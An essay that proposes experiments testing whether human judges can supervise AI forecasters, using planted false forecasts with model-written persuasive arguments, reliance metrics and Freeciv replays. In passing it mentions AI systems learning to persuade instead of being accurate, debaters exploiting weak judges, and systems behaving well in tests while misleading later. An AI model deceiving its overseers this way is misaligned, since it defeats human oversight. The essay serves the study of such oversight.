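Researchers could start with 700 yes/no questions that will resolve within three months. On the first day, they would record a strong AI system's forecast and reasons for each one. The judges would be members of the public, experienced amateurs and Pros. Each judge would write down a probability, receive whatever help her group gets, and then give a final probability. Comparing the two probabilities would show how far the help moved her. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) used the same order in a forecasting game in which people played city managers and could get advice from an AI or a human expert.

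| Group | What the judge sees before her final forecast |
|---|---|
| No help | Only the question again, with the same time to reconsider |
| Forecast only | The system's probability |
| Forecast with reasons | The probability and the system's case for it |
| Two arguments | The probability, the case for it, and a second copy's case against it |
| Consistency audit | The probability, the system's forecasts on related questions, and any contradictions among them |

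In each group that gets help, half the judges would receive only genuine advice. For the other half, the researchers would replace one forecast in five with a bad one, for example by changing 70% to 25%, and have the model write the most convincing case it could for the false number. The judges would know that some of the advice might be wrong, but not which.

The audit would catch these forgeries too easily if the researchers changed one number and left the related forecasts alone. They should also try a harder version in which they change the related forecasts to be consistent with the false one. The audit would probably find little in that version.

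Studies of other tasks give some idea of what to expect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked sentences with a model's help. They relied on the model too much when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence. Showing them two contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce this overreliance. So the group that gets reasons may do worse against bad advice than the group that gets only a number. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers to questions the model wasn't confident about. Their accuracy rose by 17 points where the model's answer was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong.

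A second opinion can also make people too suspicious. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found that people who always saw one accepted less bad advice from an AI system but also rejected more good advice. When people could choose whether to ask a peer, the second opinion sometimes led them to accept less bad advice without rejecting more good advice. The experiment might therefore include a version in which judges see the opposing argument only if they ask for it.

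Showing reasons is also less useful if they aren't the real basis of the forecast. Coefficient Giving describes testing this by changing the fact a model cites and seeing whether its answer changes. If a system gives a strike a 60% chance because the union has scheduled a vote, its forecast should fall when it is told the vote has been called off.

### Measuring good supervision

The judges' final scores should be compared with the scores they would have got by copying the system every time. Improving on their own unaided forecasts doesn't show that their oversight helps, because anyone can do that by copying a better forecaster. If a judge scores worse than she would have by copying, her supervision has made the forecasts worse.

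Researchers also need to know how much bad advice judges catch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats good reliance on AI as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance as how often they don't switch when it is right. Neither measure works directly for forecasts, since a 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. Researchers can solve this problem by planting bad advice, because they know which forecasts they altered.

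All the numbers in the following example are invented. The system has a Brier score of 0.15, the judge alone has 0.20, and the altered forecasts have 0.35. One forecast in five is altered. A judge who copies everything scores

0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.19

Now let c be the share of bad advice that she catches and r the share of good advice that she wrongly rejects. Whenever she rejects advice, she uses her own forecast. If her own forecasts are equally good throughout, her score is

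0.19 − 0.03c + 0.04r

| Judge | Bad advice caught | Good advice rejected | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 0% | 0% | 0.190 |
| Ignores everything | 100% | 100% | 0.200 |
| Suspicious | 80% | 60% | 0.190 |
| Discerning | 60% | 20% | 0.180 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.160 |

The suspicious judge rejects more bad advice than the discerning one, but she also rejects so much good advice that she does no better overall than if she had copied everything. Researchers therefore have to report the shares of both bad and good advice that judges reject. If they reported only the share of bad advice, a second opinion that made judges more suspicious of all advice could look like a success.

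The result also depends on how common bad advice is. If only one forecast in fifty is altered, copying everything scores 0.154 and the discerning judge scores 0.162, so her supervision does more harm than good. It would help only if she rejected almost no good advice. But the reason for supervising may be to catch one terrible piece of advice in a thousand, which average scores can hide.

Judges often move part of the way towards advice instead of fully accepting or rejecting it. If a judge starts at 40%, sees a forecast of 70% and ends at 60%, she has moved two thirds of the way. Researchers could subtract the average movement towards false forecasts from the average movement towards genuine ones. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues for a measure like this instead of the judge's accuracy. Its measure compares the score an AI system earns by arguing for the true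 answer with the score it earns by arguing for a false one. If judges move 60% of the way towards genuine forecasts and 55% towards false ones, a system trained to persuade them would gain little by being truthful.

### Objections to the test

Forecasting doesn't need human supervision when questions resolve soon, because developers can train a system directly on outcomes, which works better than training on any judge's assessments. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains on outcomes, and argues that a model acting as judge may pass on its own biases, since it only re-examines the information that the forecaster already had. The experiment, however, is meant to find kinds of supervision that work when there are no outcomes, so the researchers withhold the outcomes and use them only to grade the judges.

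The objection does show a weakness in the design, though. Supervision that works on a system that learned accuracy from outcomes might fail on one trained on people's approval, which may have learned to be convincing. Researchers could train one copy of a model on outcomes and another on judges' ratings of its reasoning, then test whether judges can tell which copy deserves more trust.

Contests also give systems little incentive to mislead anyone, because the scoring rules reward honest probabilities. The mistakes that judges would see in practice are therefore things like misread criteria and old news. The planted forecasts are meant to fill this gap, but a model told to defend 25% may be easier to catch than one that has learned through practice what fools people. Carro and colleagues mention experiments in which debaters trained with a weaker model as judge learned to exploit its mistakes.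 A tougher test would reward the writer of the false arguments whenever the judge's forecast got worse. Even that test would provide little evidence about a system that behaves well in tests and misleads people later.

For ordinary questions, it is often sensible for the judge to trust whichever system has the best record without trying to understand its forecasts. That is why copying the system is the standard that judges have to beat. But Coefficient Giving says that a good record is often not enough to convince decision-makers. Telling the Future adds that they need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. The fruit company, for example, can't work out from a probability alone what to do if the fungus spreads.

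Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. People in his movement had put a great deal of money and effort into achieving such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what the systems are good at, and admitted that he was rejecting them the first time their forecasts seriously challenged his views. His reason may well be right, because the systems' records come from very different questions. But someone who just didn't like the answer would give the same reason, and the records can't show which explains his decision.

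Chance is a more practical problem. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one, and that Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions. The difference between two forecasters' Brier scores on one question has a standard deviation of

2 × |f − g| × √(p(1 − p))

where f and g are their forecasts and p is the true probability. If the truth is 70%, the judge says 70% and the system says 60%, the judge gains 0.01 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.09. An experiment made up of such questions would need about 660 of them to detect her advantage reliably. Recruiting more judges doesn't solve this, because everyone who answers a question is graded on the same outcome.

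Measuring the share of bad advice caught requires far fewer questions. The researchers know which forecasts they altered, so they don't have to wait for outcomes, and luck in the outcomes doesn't affect the result. They would need about 170 pieces of bad advice per group to distinguish a group that catches 60% from one that catches 45%, or somewhat more because each judge sees several. They would still need the outcomes to find out whether the system's real forecasts deserved trust, and an altered forecast might occasionally turn out better than the one it replaced.

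Forecasts can also change the events they describe. If a trusted system gives a bank a 40% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it forecasts a shortage, the government may build up stocks and prevent it, making a good forecast look like a mistake. Researchers can avoid this in an experiment by keeping the forecasts private until the questions resolve. But people outside experiments want forecasts so that they can act on them, and once they do, the outcome is no longer a fair test of the original forecast.

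Finally, a system that is good at short yes/no questions may not be good at others. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models on simulated worlds and found that more capable models did better on yes/no questions (a correlation of +0.45) but worse on questions about the same worlds that asked for a range of possible values far in the future (−0.42). The yes/no questions missed this problem because each tested only one threshold, and the models' largest errors involved very high values. A judge who chose a system by its record on yes/no questions could therefore pick the wrong one for long-range planning.

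### Answers that come late or never

People would most need to supervise AI forecasters on questions that don't resolve in time to be useful. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues say that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for threats to humanity's survival, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

Some of these questions concern AI safety. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems do much of the research on making their successors safe. These systems would have to estimate the probability that the next one isn't secretly working against its developers. The paper says this involves tasks that have no clear standard for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation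 Redwood Research, says that systems trusted with such decisions need good judgement even where they get little or no feedback. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that without a way to check the truth, powerful tools could mislead people without anyone noticing.

When the answer is many years away, agreement between forecasters is only limited evidence that they are right. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, and gave 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. All three may have relied on the same history of failed vaccines, and if that history is a poor guide to the next 14 years, all three forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

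One remedy is to look for earlier questions that bear on the distant one. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and came up with 75 such questions about the risks of AI. The banana forecast, again with invented numbers, shows how this might help a judge. A system gives a 30% chance that the Cavendish will fall below half of exports by 2034. It puts the chance at 60% if a major exporter loses a fifth of its crop to the fungus by 2028, and at 20% otherwise. These forecasts are consistent only if the crop loss has a 25% chance, since 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. In 2028, six years before the main question resolves, the judge can grade the 25% forecast, which is part of the system's reasoning, but she still can't check the 60% and the 20%.

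Conditional questions are hard to score even in the short run. A forecast of how share prices will move if the Democrats win an election can't be scored if the Republicans win. When the condition has a 20% chance of being met, researchers need about five times as many questions to get the same number of scored forecasts as with unconditional ones.

Causal questions are a worse problem, because a correct conditional forecast may not answer them. Alexander's example is whether electing Democrats harms the economy. The following table uses invented numbers for a case in which the election winner has no effect on the economy.

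| Economy before the election | Chance of this | Democrats win | Recession next year, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Good | 50% | 30% | 10% |

A recession follows 32% of Democratic victories and 17% of Republican ones, simply because a bad economy helps Democrats win and then continues after the election. A system that forecast these rates would get excellent scores, but a judge who used its forecasts to decide how to vote would be misled.

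The problem in the example disappears when the two election results are compared under the same economic conditions. In a bad economy, the chance of a recession is 40% whichever candidate wins. A real election has many more background conditions, and ten yes/no conditions make 1,024 combinations. Alexander notes that this is too many to ask a person about but not too many for an AI system, and that at least one company tries something similar. There are no studies of how well it works, and nobody can rerun an election to find out what the other candidate would have done.

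AI progress poses a different problem: many of the questions resolve fairly soon, but forecasters keep making the same mistake. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. He counts among their failures a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts reply that these underestimates amount to a single mistake, since all AI abilities tend to advance together.

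Which side is right makes little difference to a judge. If a system underestimates the general speed of progress, all its forecasts about AI will be too low, and a consistency audit may not reveal the error. Alexander asked staff at the Forecasting Research Institute whether one could tell a system to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress. They said the system just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what those views imply.

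Forethought suggests training capable models only on old text, which would allow tests of long-range forecasting without a long wait. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1990 could forecast events in 2010. Human judges couldn't take part in the usual way because they know what happened. The judge would have to be a weaker model trained on the same text, and Carro's results are a reason not to assume that people would judge as that model does.

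### Replaying the future in Freeciv

The Forecasting Research Institute has found a way to score causal forecasts in a simulated world that it can replay. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which computer-controlled nations build cities, develop technology and fight each other. The researchers save a game at turn 60 and write a report of about 300 lines, with tables and maps, on each nation's cities, money, technology and army. Forecasters read the report and answer questions such as whether the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers then continue the game and score the answers.

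To test a causal forecast, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and continue playing. In one trial, they switched a nation's government to a republic, and in another, they gave it 500 gold. Forecasters who know about the change predict what will happen in the altered game, which the researchers can compare with the original.

The trials suggest that such forecasts are difficult. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions but 0.360 when the government became a republic, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The conditional wording wasn't the problem, because the model scored 0.165 when the researchers used that wording but changed nothing in the game. Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight.

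The game would also avoid several problems with testing oversight on real events, because no news reports can leak the answers, the forecasts can't affect the outcome, and nobody has to wait for it. Lee and colleagues suggest continuing each saved game many times with different random numbers, which would show how often an event happens instead of whether it happened once. In the earlier example, where the judge said 70% and the system 60%, scoring against the average of 100 replays would reduce the standard deviation from 0.09 to 0.009. If every question were like that one, seven questions would be enough instead of 660. Real questions would differ more, so the reduction would be smaller, but still very large.

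An experiment with human judges could therefore use the same groups as before, with Freeciv reports instead of news. It would first have to show that the AI system is the better forecaster. On yes/no questions about the game, nine models averaged a Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns ahead and 0.287 at 150 turns ahead. A judge who ignored them and always said 50% would have done better on the longer-range questions. The only human data come from ten people who answered 24 questions, and their combined forecasts were about as good as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

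Skill in the game is also an imperfect guide to skill elsewhere. On yes/no questions, the models' Freeciv scores correlated at 0.43 with their scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The nations in the game follow fixed rules, whereas real governments bluff and adapt. Unlike real judges, those in the game would have no money or political hopes that depend on how many cities the Komi build, so the game can't test whether people would accept good advice they don't want to hear, as Alexander had to consider with the treaty.
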